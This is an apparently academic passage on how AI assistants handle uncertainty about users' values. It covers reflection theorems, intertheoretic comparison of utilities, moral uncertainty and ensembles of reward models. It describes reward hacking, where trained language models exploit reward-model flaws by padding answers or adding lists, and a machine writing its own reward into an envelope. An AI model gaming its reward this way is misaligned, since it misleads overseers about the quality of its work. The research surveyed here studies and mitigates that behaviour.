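
### Learning that needs no prior answer

London and Mohseni prove that investigating values can be worthwhile even when those values aren't settled. They start from the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that, under broad conditions, free evidence can't lower a rational person's expected utility. They then prove a counterpart for thinking about one's own values.

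In their model, a person begins with a coarse description of an option and refines it by distinguishing versions she hadn't considered. Suppose the novelist values the year of writing at 5, then realises she could spend it alone at home or in a shared studio. She expects that after thinking it over she will value one version at 8 and the other at 2, but she can't yet tell which. If she went ahead without thinking, she would be equally likely to end up with either, for an average value of 5, whereas thinking first would let her choose the version worth 8.

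In general, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the values she will give the two versions of option $A$ after reflection, and let $q$ be the probability that taking $A$ without distinguishing them would lead to the first. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u_1,u_2)] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2] \;=\; U_0(A),$$

where $U_0(A)$ is what she thinks $A$ is worth now. The inequality holds because the larger of two different numbers exceeds any mixture of them. It requires some chance that the two versions will differ in value to her. If thinking takes effort, and each round of it gains less than the one before, she should continue until the expected gain no longer covers the effort.

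The equality on the right is an assumption, which London and Mohseni call the *refinement reflection principle*. It requires a person's present valuation to equal the average of the valuations she expects to have after reflection. If she expects reflection to lower her valuation of an option, she should already value it less. Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics has the same form, and both derive from a principle about beliefs that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984.

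The theorem preserves much of the analogy with evidence. Reflection, like a second look at a roadside shape, is worth some effort because it can lead to a better choice. But the proof treats $u_1$ and $u_2$ only as the values the novelist will arrive at, and doesn't require them to be correct. She could check her calibration by recording how well she predicts her own conclusions, but this wouldn't show that the conclusions were right. The theorem therefore gives people a reason to examine their values even if there is no settled answer to find.

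The reflection principle also limits the result. The user who would come to love conspiracy videos violates it, because he values them at −100 now and knows that he would value them at 100 later. London and Mohseni say they are modelling people who make existing commitments more precise, and they exclude experiences that transform what someone wants. Their theorem therefore applies when the novelist thinks over her year, but not when an assistant talks her into loving it. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, since an assistant that suggests which distinctions to consider can also steer her conclusion.

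London and Mohseni also show that refinement can dissolve a dilemma without settling any weights. Suppose the novelist discovers that her school would let her teach three days a week, and that this arrangement scores (11, 11). It beats X and Y at every weight, so she no longer needs to know how much creative work security is worth. Two people can benefit in the same way. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The theorem guarantees only some chance of such a discovery, provided that the person's expectations leave room for it, so the novelist would still be torn if her school refused.

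### The Bayesian's replies

Supporters of the hidden-quantity view can first reply that using a probability does no harm. If the machine uses the average weight of 0.5, and 0.5 is one of the acceptable weights, then the option it picks is best under an acceptable weighting. Levi would allow that option too, so the machine never makes a choice that the set of acceptable weights rules out. It has to choose somehow, and using the average keeps it from making a series of trades that starts with the improved X and ends with the original.

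This is a good reply where only the choice matters, but it doesn't remove the machine's incentive to spend effort searching for an exact weight that doesn't exist. It also makes the machine break every near tie the same way for everyone. If a million users torn between Y and the improved X ask the assistant, it recommends the improved X to all of them, though many might have committed themselves to Y if it had left the choice to them.

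A more ambitious reply treats the gap itself as the hidden quantity. Even if the novelist has no exact weight, there may be a fact about which weights she finds acceptable, and a machine can learn that. It could vary the security score of X and note when she declines to rank it against Y. If she declines between 4.3 and 23.3, her acceptable weights run from 0.3 to 0.7. The machine's uncertainty about these two limits is ordinary epistemic uncertainty, which her answers reduce. If Broome is right, the limits are blurred, and the machine can learn them only roughly. This approach extends Bayesian learning to people with incomplete preferences, provided that they are allowed to answer "neither". But even a machine that knew both limits exactly would find neither X nor Y better, so it would still need a rule for acting that expected utility doesn't supply.

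The most important reply concerns wants that are unsettled or changing. A Bayesian can define what the novelist wants as the conclusion she would reach after informed and careful reflection, free from the machine's influence. The machine then has a hypothetical fact to learn, and her hasty remarks and passing moods become evidence about it. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version of this idea for humanity as a whole, called *coherent extrapolated volition*.

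Armstrong and colleagues give a formal version. If engineers tell a machine to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write in the envelope itself. It gains nothing by doing so if they instead tell it to maximise the reward the person *would* have written had they never switched the machine on. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this method makes any process for learning rewards uninfluenceable. In the career example, the child could treat as correct whatever her mother would have said if the child had gone straight to her. Her father's answer then matters only as evidence of what her mother would say.

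The device works by choosing the mother. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about any rule that favours one version of a person's wants. They see nothing wrong with such a rule if it leads to good behaviour, but choosing the version is a normative decision, and serving that version can still push people away from it, as happens to the reluctant poet. Spizzirri extends the worry to philosophers who think that rational procedures construct moral truths. Christine Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas describe different procedures, and we can't tell from data about behaviour which one to use.

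How much this matters depends on whether different reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same verdict. If the novelist would reach the same verdict whether she talked to her editor or her sister first, the order doesn't matter, and her wants are much like the shape at the roadside. If the verdicts would differ, the designer could assign them probabilities, but these wouldn't represent ignorance, because someone who knew everything said in both conversations would still have to decide which one counts.

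Bayesians can reply that perception depends on decisions too. Someone has to decide whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian before anyone can label the images. But the car should avoid her under either label, whereas the decision about whose conversation counts could determine whether the assistant encourages the novelist to leave her job.

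## Whether rival accounts of what is good can be averaged

Suppose a designer has settled whose conclusion counts, so there is a definite fact about what the novelist wants that the machine doesn't know. The standard advice is to score each action under every hypothesis about what she wants and take the average, weighted by probability, as the household robot did when it chose between tea and coffee. But averaging the scores requires a shared unit, and different hypotheses about what someone wants don't come with one.

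Uncertainty about what a roadside shape is doesn't raise this problem for a car, because the same scale of harm applies whatever the shape turns out to be. The problem arises when the harms themselves are uncertain. Suppose the software gives a 0.1% chance that the shape is a pedestrian, and its designers think hitting a pedestrian is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. If they set the harm of a needless stop at 1, the harm of hitting a pedestrian averages 5,050, and the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above about 0.02%. If they instead set the harm of hitting a pedestrian at 1, the harm of a needless stop averages 0.00505, and the car should brake only when the chance is above about 0.5%. The car therefore brakes under the first calculation but not the second, although the designers' beliefs are the same in both.

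### An average without a common unit

In *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, Chris_Leong (2019) suggested that the two might be interchangeable. Someone who discovers that apples are twice as valuable as she thought could pretend that she had received twice as many apples. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, replied with an example in which the conversion needs an extra choice because there are even odds that a human life is worth the same as a chicken's or a million times as much.

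| Unit | Average value of a human life | Average value of a chicken's life | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human life is worth 1 | 1 | 0.5000005 | about 2 |
| A chicken's life is worth 1 | 500,000.5 | 1 | about 500,000 |

If someone can save either one human or a thousand chickens, the first row implies that they should save the chickens, and the second implies that they should save the human. The choice between these two units decides every such case in which the number of chickens is between two and 500,000. Other units could make one human worth any number of chickens between one and a million.

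The reason is that a utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary. If $u_i$ describes a set of preferences, so does $a_i u_i + b_i$ for any positive $a_i$. With probabilities $p_i$, the average for an option $x$ is

$$\sum_i p_i\,\bigl(a_i u_i(x) + b_i\bigr) \;=\; \sum_i (p_i a_i)\,u_i(x) \;+\; \text{a constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every option, so it never affects a choice, but the multipliers do, because each $a_i$ is multiplied by the probability $p_i$ in the sum. Multiplying one account's values by ten therefore has the same effect on the decision as multiplying its odds by ten. Even if a machine estimated its probabilities carefully, its choices could still be determined by a unit that somebody picked for convenience.

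Another contributor to the discussion pointed out that the writer Brian Tomasik had treated this as a version of the *two-envelopes problem*. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and someone picks one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold half or twice as much as hers, which averages 1.25 times as much, so it seems she should swap. But by the same reasoning, she should then swap back. Her mistake is to use "the amount in my envelope" as a unit when that amount differs between the two cases. Counting in pounds avoids the mistake. If the envelopes hold £10 and £20, each is worth £15 on average. "The value of a human life" may also stand for different amounts under the two accounts of humans and chickens, but there is no obvious common unit, like the pound, in which to compare them.

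Decision theorists call the average over utility functions *expected expected utility*. For a decision $d$ with possible outcomes $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{EEU}(d) = \sum_u P(u) \sum_x P(x \mid d)\,u(x).$$

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, warned that decisions based on averaging expected utility over several possible utility functions depend on how each function happens to be represented, and used the basic axioms of decision theory to examine when such decisions make sense. Under those axioms, one set of preferences over gambles yields one utility function. Averaging over several functions treats uncertainty about which one is a person's own as a further gamble, whose prizes are pairs such as tea for a tea lover and coffee for a coffee lover. The average is meaningful only if someone specifies how those pairs compare.

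In the simplest case, the candidate utility functions can be averaged because they all agree on the best and worst outcomes, and the gap between those outcomes matters equally under each. We can then set the worst at 0 and the best at 1, and every other utility becomes a probability. If the novelist values a blunt reply at 0.7, she is indifferent between the reply and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. If the machine gives even odds to 0.7 and 0.4, averaging them to 0.55 is as legitimate as saying that a coin toss between a 70% gamble and a 40% gamble gives a 55% chance of the best outcome.

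The condition fails when only tea and coffee are on offer, because a tea lover and a coffee lover disagree about which is better. In an assistance game, the designer has to supply the missing comparison when writing the reward function. The household robot's designer did this by giving the right drink a value of 1 for both kinds of drinker.

### Setting the unit by rule

Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of *intertheoretic comparison*, because they met it when asking how someone should act when uncertain which moral theory is true. One response is to impose a common scale by rule. In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, liken this to range voting, in which every voter scores the candidates on the same fixed scale. They prefer to give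 every theory the same *variance*, the average squared distance of its values from their mean, by dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation.

The two rules can disagree even in a small example. Suppose there are four options and two accounts of what is good, $u$ with credence 0.48 and $v$ with credence 0.52.

| | A | B | C | D | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
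| Value under $u$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.433 |
| Value under $v$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average after dividing by range | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 | | |
| Average after dividing by standard deviation | 1.11 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0 | | |

Normalizing by range puts B and C in a tie for first, because $v$ is slightly more probable than $u$. Normalizing by variance puts A first. Three of the four values under $u$ are the same, so $u$ has a smaller standard deviation, and rescaling leaves a larger gap between A and the other options. The two rules give different answers whenever the credence in $u$ is between about 46.4% and 50%.

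Both rules also respond to things that seem irrelevant. B and C are equally good under either account, so C adds nothing to the choice. But removing C makes the two standard deviations equal, and the variance rule then favours B instead of A. Duplicates don't affect the range rule, but terrible options can. Suppose we add an option E worth 0 under $u$ and −9 under $v$. Nobody would choose E, but it stretches the range of $v$ to 10, so the advantage of B over A under $v$ shrinks to a tenth and A wins. A designer can avoid some of this by measuring range or variance over all possible options rather than those on offer. To use variance, she must then decide how to count the possible options, including which ones are duplicates.

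MacAskill and colleagues defend variance as the way to give each theory "equal say", and illustrate the need for this with two views about population. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism by the mean. Setting the two scales equal in a world with one person makes the stakes in our world of billions nearly always far larger on the total view, so that view determines almost every choice. If the scales are set equal in a world of $10^{100}$ people, the average view does instead.

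Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, replies that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. He also objects that people who use such a rule impose a comparison on the theories without finding out how their values actually compare. MacAskill and colleagues accept the point about fairness where a real comparison exists, and recommend normalizing by variance only where there is none.

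That restriction matters a great deal for a household robot. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the woman slightly prefers tea to coffee and a 40% chance that tea makes her ill. If those are the only two drinks available, both rules make the gap between them equally large under each hypothesis, so the robot serves tea. Equalizing the gaps removes the difference that should have decided the choice, since making her ill is much worse than serving a drink she likes slightly less.

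### Money, effort and other anchors

In the LessWrong discussion, a contributor called cousin_it gave Garrabrant a practical answer: someone who can say how much money she would pay to save a human life under each hypothesis can convert both into dollars. Garrabrant replied that this only holds the value of a dollar fixed instead of the value of a chicken. cousin_it then suggested a more basic unit, the effort a person would make, which she ultimately measures in her own pleasure and pain. Stuart Armstrong added that the range rule could be seen as a formal version of this, since it measures each goal by what a person could achieve if she devoted herself to it entirely.

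Choosing an anchor, something whose value is held fixed so that rival accounts can be compared, is itself a judgement about value. This is true even of money, which we use to compare so many things. A dollar is worth what one can do with it, which may depend on the question in doubt. If chickens matter as much as people, a dollar that helps to rescue a hen does far more good than it does if chickens hardly matter. Someone who holds the value of a dollar fixed across the two accounts assumes that this difference doesn't change what a dollar is worth. Her choices can't show whether she is right, because each account predicts only how she would trade dollars, chickens and people against one another if it were true.

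Even an anchor that two theories seem to share may not give a stable exchange rate between them. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with *prioritarianism*, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both theories imply that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so one might set the value of saving a life equal under both. Suppose utilitarians value a life by its length in years, prioritarians value it by the square root of its length, and a drug gives a patient nine more years. If the patient is 16, the gain is 9 for the utilitarian and $\sqrt{25}-\sqrt{16}=1$ for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If she is 64, the prioritarian gain is $\sqrt{73}-\sqrt{64}\approx 0.54$, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones. The exchange rate therefore depends on the patient, even though both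 theories give the same two-to-one ratio in each case.

Sepielli thinks that people sometimes already have a comparison between the rival views in mind. He imagines a student who learns about factory farming and comes to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to human beings. She now thinks factory farming might be terrible, and it would be odd for her to conclude instead that cruelty to humans might not be so bad. Cruelty to humans is therefore equally wrong on both of the views she is comparing, which gives her a common scale.

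This is persuasive about the student, and it suggests an answer to Garrabrant's puzzle. Someone who has always valued people and begins to wonder whether chickens matter as much would hold the value of a human life fixed. By the first row of the table, she would then save two chickens rather than one person. Most people would find that absurd, although the fault may be in giving even odds to the idea that chickens and people matter equally. Someone who started out caring about chickens and then began to suspect that people matter a million times more would hold the value of a chicken fixed and save the person. Two people with the same probabilities would act differently because they had the ideas in a different order. Sepielli could say that they are uncertain about different pairs of theories. A machine's designers must therefore specify which pair they intend, since a machine that starts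 with a list of hypotheses has no earlier opinion to hold fixed.

In reward models based on the Bradley–Terry model, the unit of reward reflects how consistently people choose. Suppose a machine gives a 60% chance that a woman would pick tea over coffee 73% of the time, and a 40% chance that she would pick coffee 95% of the time. The gaps in reward between the two drinks are then about 1 and 3, so the average favours coffee by 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1. This average makes sense only if people choose more consistently when they care more, but someone who orders coffee every morning out of habit may hardly care which drink they get.

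### Choosing without comparing

Some proposals avoid using a common unit. The simplest, which MacAskill and colleagues call *My Favorite Theory*, is to act on whichever theory one finds most probable. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how one counts theories. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She gives 60% credence to utilitarianism, which permits this, and 40% to a theory that forbids it, so under this rule she should kill. She then realises that she had been counting two slightly different versions of utilitarianism as one, and that each has a credence of 30%. The theory that forbids killing is now the most probable, so she should not kill, even though both versions of utilitarianism still permit it.

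Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a form of this proposal, count two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues object with the example of a person who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which disagree with one another only in rare cases. If she might face one of those cases, the versions count as separate theories, and she would have to follow utilitarianism even where the other 98% of her credence is against it.

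*My Favorite Option* avoids the counting problem by selecting the option most likely to be right, but it doesn't account for how wrong the alternatives might be. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. She thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to matter as much as a human's or not at all.

| | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if only Anne counts | Value if both count | Average |
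|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the dose | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the dose is certain not to be the best option, so *My Favorite Option* rules it out. But its result is within two points of the best whichever view is true, while the alternatives risk losing about 50 points. The averages in the table use Anne's welfare as an anchor, but the case for splitting the dose is strong under a wide range of units.

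The Borda rule, another voting method, gives each option points for the number of options it beats under each theory. It needs only rankings, and it would leave Susan's three options tied because it treats a loss of one point and a loss of 49 alike. So these methods avoid having to compare theories, but they ignore how much is at stake, which averaging was meant to take into account. A more cautious designer could try many defensible units and act where they all agree, but that amounts to using a set of utility functions, which may not narrow the choice to one option.

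### Whether moral doubt should count like factual doubt

Even a perfect common scale would not settle whether people should use it to weigh their moral doubts. Sepielli argues that they should treat these doubts more or less like doubts about facts. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in twenty years, and that a device costing a million dollars could deflect it if engineers build it now. They should obviously build it, though the money will almost certainly be wasted. By the same reasoning, a modest chance that killing animals for food is gravely wrong may be a good reason not to do it, even for someone who thinks it is probably fine.

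One objection is that a basic moral claim is necessarily true or necessarily false, so it makes no sense to assign it a probability. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the thousandth digit of π is also fixed by necessity, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7.

The most direct argument for treating moral and factual uncertainty alike is about a woman who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decisions, it could be very valuable for her to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre.

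Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that moral uncertainty should be treated like factual uncertainty. In one of his examples, Carla is baking for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly holds sweetener but might hold arsenic. Using it would be reckless even if it turned out to be sweetener. In another, Martha wants a steak and has studied the arguments about eating meat. She has concluded that it is permissible, which is true in the story, but she isn't certain. Weatherson thinks she does nothing wrong by ordering the steak.

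He first attacks the simplest rule for moral caution, under which it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. If Martha were sure of this rule and knew she was unsure whether eating the steak was wrong, she could deduce that it was wrong, and so could no longer be unsure. Defenders of moral caution can avoid this problem by distinguishing two senses of "ought". Susan, for instance, ought to split the dose given her doubts, even though she is certain that some other option is right.

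Weatherson's main argument is about motives. By assumption, Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner and has no duty to, so her only reason for choosing tofu would be a wish to avoid doing wrong, whatever wrong turns out to be. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson calls this motive *moral fetishism*. A good person rescues a drowning child for the child's sake and doesn't first need to think that rescue is morally right. Weatherson gives a parallel case about a person's own welfare. Bob gets nothing out of paintings, but a colleague has given him a slight reason to think that appreciating beauty is part of a good life. Weatherson thinks Bob can walk past a gallery without being irrational.

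Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering blame. If people's moral beliefs determined how they should act, someone certain of a terrible moral view would be blameless for acting on it, because she would be acting as she should. Harman thinks this is false. She describes a father who has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter. He is 90% sure that he should, but a speaker has led him to give a 10% chance to the view that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, averaging implies that he should break his promise. Harman thinks that he should teach her, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused. If Harman is right, the problem of comparing theories has no practical importance.

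The reply to the charge of fetishism is fairly strong. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, points out that someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that animal suffering matters morally can be moved by the suffering itself, though less strongly than if she were certain, so she doesn't need a separate desire to be moral. He also argues that a bad motive for following a rule wouldn't show that the rule is false. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that the example of Bob works because an hour in a gallery always takes time from something else. If Bob had two equally easy ways home and one went past beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one in case it does him good.

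Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, explains the difference between Carla and Martha without appealing to whether their doubt is moral or factual. Eating one steak is a small matter compared with a poisoning, and Martha has studied the question and is about 90% sure of her view. Field changes these features one at a time. Martha looks less innocent if she is deciding on a lifetime of eating meat. So does Louise, who suspects that wishful thinking has influenced her view, and Nora, who is as confident as Martha but hasn't bothered to study the question. In a case of factual doubt, most people think it permissible to drive to an art gallery despite the small chance of killing someone on the way. People tolerate some moral and factual risks and condemn others, as one would expect if the same considerations applied to both kinds.

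Harman's argument is harder to answer. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, and say Susan is blameless because she did her best to find out what was right. Sepielli bases his rules on the probabilities that moral claims deserve rather than on the confidence a person happens to have. On that approach, the father's 10% confidence should be given no weight if the speaker's arguments are worthless.

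Both replies work best when a bad moral view is also badly supported. In a review of Weatherson's later book *Normative Externalism*, the philosopher Bruce Russell (2020) defends a similar test of whether people did their best with the evidence they had and should have had. He accepts a consequence that many people will dislike. If Huckleberry Finn had carefully weighed what his parents, friends and teachers told him against what he knew of Jim, who had escaped from slavery, and had then handed Jim over to the authorities, he would have done wrong but would not have been to blame.

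### A machine unsure only of its user's wants

Most of this dispute doesn't concern a machine that is uncertain only about what its user wants. Whether the novelist wants a blunt reply is a fact about her, and neither Weatherson nor Harman denies that uncertainty about such facts should affect what one does. The assistant is in Carla's position with her unmarked bottle. It moves closer to Martha's position if its designers tell it to do what is right, or what is good for the user whether she wants it or not. An assistant with those instructions might send Bob to the gallery because of his colleague's theory.

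The charge of fetishism fits the robot in an assistance game fairly well, since its only objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, whatever they turn out to be. That would be disturbing in a friend, whom we expect to care about the novel and the novelist. But the charge is a criticism of a person's character, and the designers of an assistant may have good reason to want a machine that doesn't favour bluntness or gentleness for its own sake.

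The problem of the unit remains even when the question isn't a moral one, because it comes from averaging itself. For a single user and a small question, a reasonable common unit is usually available. Whether the woman prefers tea or coffee, her job, rent and dislike of waiting are the same. If the robot assumes that ten minutes of her time matter equally to her under both hypotheses, it can ask how long she would wait for each drink and compare the answers. Her choices can't prove that assumption, but it would be strange to doubt it.

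The assumption becomes less plausible as the hypotheses cover more of her life. Suppose the machine is unsure whether she lives mainly for her writing or for her family. Ten minutes of her time, a thousand pounds and a year of good health may each be worth different amounts to her on the two hypotheses, so there may be nothing whose value can be held fixed. Advising her on whether to leave her teaching job is much more like this case than like choosing a drink.

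## Whether ensembles of reward models detect errors about values

When engineers combine the scores of several reward models, they are averaging different estimates of what people want. They usually also hope that disagreement among the models will reveal errors. An ensemble of pedestrian detectors should disagree about a shape unlike anything in its training images, and reward models might likewise disagree where they have learned people's wants badly. Developers could then lower the scores of the answers in dispute or ask a person about them.

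This matters most when developers use the reward to train a language model, because training favours answers with high scores. Even if a reward model's overestimates and underestimates cancel out over all answers, the answers with the highest scores will tend to be ones it overrates. As training continues, the reward can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*, or *reward hacking* when the language model has learned to exploit a particular flaw in the reward.

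### Building an ensemble and combining its scores

Gleave and Irving built their ensemble in a typical way. For each member, they copied a pretrained language model, replaced its last layer with a new random one that outputs a single number, and trained the whole network on people's comparisons of summaries. Each time, they gave a random half of the comparisons double weight and left out the rest.

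Developers then combine the members' scores for an answer into one number. The simplest choice is the mean. More cautious developers use the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation or the variance. Under the cautious rules, an answer loses reward if one member scores it far below the others.

Combining scores like this requires a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the members' scores a common unit but not a common zero point. Labellers compare only answers to the same request, so a member's scores can contain a different arbitrary constant for each request. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that these constants make the minimum and the median meaningless.

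Suppose model A favours a blunt reply by one point and model B favours a gentle one by two.

| | Blunt reply | Gentle reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum after adding 5 to A's scores | 0 | 2 |
| Minimum after adding 5 to B's scores | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum after centring each model's scores on zero | −1 | −0.5 |

Changing the constants can make the minimum favour either reply or produce a tie, even though neither model's predictions change. When the constants are far apart, the minimum is the score from the model with the lower constant, so the ensemble in effect uses only that model. The constants don't affect comparisons based on the mean, because each one adds the same amount to both replies' scores.

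Eisenstein and colleagues remove this freedom with the small training penalty that *RewardUQ* later adopted,

$$\eta\,\bigl(r(x,y^{+}) + r(x,y^{-})\bigr)^2,$$

which pulls the two scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero. In the last row of the table, the gentle reply wins because B favours it more strongly than A favours the blunt one. Pedestrian detectors don't need this repair, because they output probabilities, and 0 and 1 mean the same thing for every detector. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers don't need it either.

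### The early tests

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble could choose useful comparisons to label. Each method could pick 4,096 comparisons from a pool of 92,858 comparisons of summaries, repeatedly drawing 16 at random and taking the one that looked most informative. One method took the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most, and two others used different rules. None of the three did significantly better than choosing at random.

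Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's members disagreed more where their predictions were more wrong. They trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as correct, so that they could measure the error in each of the ensemble's predictions. They then calculated the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which would be 1 if the two rose together perfectly. It was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They thought that thousands of members might be enough for disagreement to predict error well, but warned that they had tested only one narrow task.

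In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues reported more encouraging results, using comparisons labelled by a synthetic judge, a model standing in for people. The cautious rules reduced reward hacking, according to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). A synthetic judge gives experimenters a fixed right answer they can look up, as a camera engineer has. It also rules out biased labels, because whatever the judge favours counts as good.

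Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering users helpfully. For a third task, summarising news articles accurately, they used a dataset about whether one text follows from another. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

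On test data resembling the training data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. On Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 25 models differed much more on newly generated answers. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time, on both the Reddit and the helpfulness tasks. So the models disagreed where the training data gave little guidance, which an ensemble needs in order to detect errors.

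Using several reward models also improved the results. The researchers had reward models pick the best of several Reddit summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with ordinary output from the language model. A single model's picks won 85.3% of the time. Picks by five models that shared their pretraining won 87.3% of the time, and picks by five with different pretraining won 90%. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about starting from one pretrained model. The rule for combining scores made little difference. Taking the mean usually worked best or nearly best, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

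The researchers also used the rewards to train language models by reinforcement learning, which moves a model much further from its starting point than picking among its answers does. In many runs, the larger reward model's scores fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. A separate language model that was not trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can miss their flaws because it shares them.

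### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined how the language models' output had changed. On the helpfulness task, about half of the answers were now lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Reddit summaries had doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post had also doubled. News summaries had become shorter and had lost many of their numbers. The ensembles didn't prevent any of these changes because all their members scored them as improvements.

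The cautious rules fail here, as a hypothetical example shows. Five reward models score two answers to the same request, one good and one padded with repetition.

| | Five models' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer | 2.1, 2.0, 2.2, 2.1, 2.0 | 2.08 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Good answer | 1.5, 1.0, 1.9, 1.2, 1.6 | 1.44 | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| Lead of the padded answer | | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

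The padded answer has the higher mean score, and both cautious rules widen its lead. The models nearly agree about the padded answer but disagree more about the good one, perhaps because few answers in the training data resemble it. The penalty for uncertainty therefore mostly lowers the good answer's score.

Choosing pairs for labelling by how much the models disagree would probably miss this pair too. The five models give the padded answer between a 57% and a 73% chance of being preferred, averaging 65%. If we split the variance of 0.227 as is done for pedestrian detectors, 0.004 comes from disagreement between the models and 0.223 from the uncertainty within each model's prediction. Only the first part, less than 2% of the total, counts as ignorance.

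Bands around the scores are more useful. *RewardUQ* draws them two standard deviations either side of the mean for ensembles of small networks. Here the padded answer's band runs from 1.91 to 2.25 and the good answer's from 0.74 to 2.14. The bands overlap, so this method would count the prediction as unconfident. A developer who asked a person about every overlapping pair would catch the error, but one who only subtracted a penalty would make it worse.

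### More members and more caution

Adding members doesn't solve the problem, as Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They studied the usual form of training, which penalises a language model for moving away from its starting point. The best possible result of such training has a known formula,

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

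where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives each answer's probability before training and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If the padded and good answers start out equally likely, a lead of 0.64 makes the padded one about twice as likely at $\lambda = 1$ and about 25 times as likely at $\lambda = 0.2$. Weakening the penalty therefore makes a given error in the reward do much more damage.

Let each ensemble member come from an independent training run, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward function over all possible runs. The mean of $n$ members typically differs from $\bar r$ by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The researchers show that a small change in the reward function changes the trained model's quality by at most a proportional amount, though the factor can be very large when $\lambda$ is small. So as $n$ grows, the result approaches that of training on $\bar r$. This is the best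 achievable language model if $\bar r$ equals the true reward function, but if the runs share a bias, it is the model that best fits the biased reward.

Suppose the padded answer is really worth 1.0, and each member's score contains a shared error of 1.08 plus an independent error of about 0.08. The mean score of 500 members would be 2.08, give or take 0.004. Averaging would remove almost all of the independent error and none of the shared error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as an explanation of what Eisenstein and colleagues saw, but ran no new experiments on ensembles. The theorem also assumes that a true reward function exists.

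Hahami and colleagues examined how much caution an ensemble's disagreement justifies. They treat the reward for an answer as a random quantity $r$, with a distribution $p$ that the members' scores approximate. They then imagine an adversary who can replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution, at a price that rises with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. After the adversary's best move, the answer is worth

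$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr],$$

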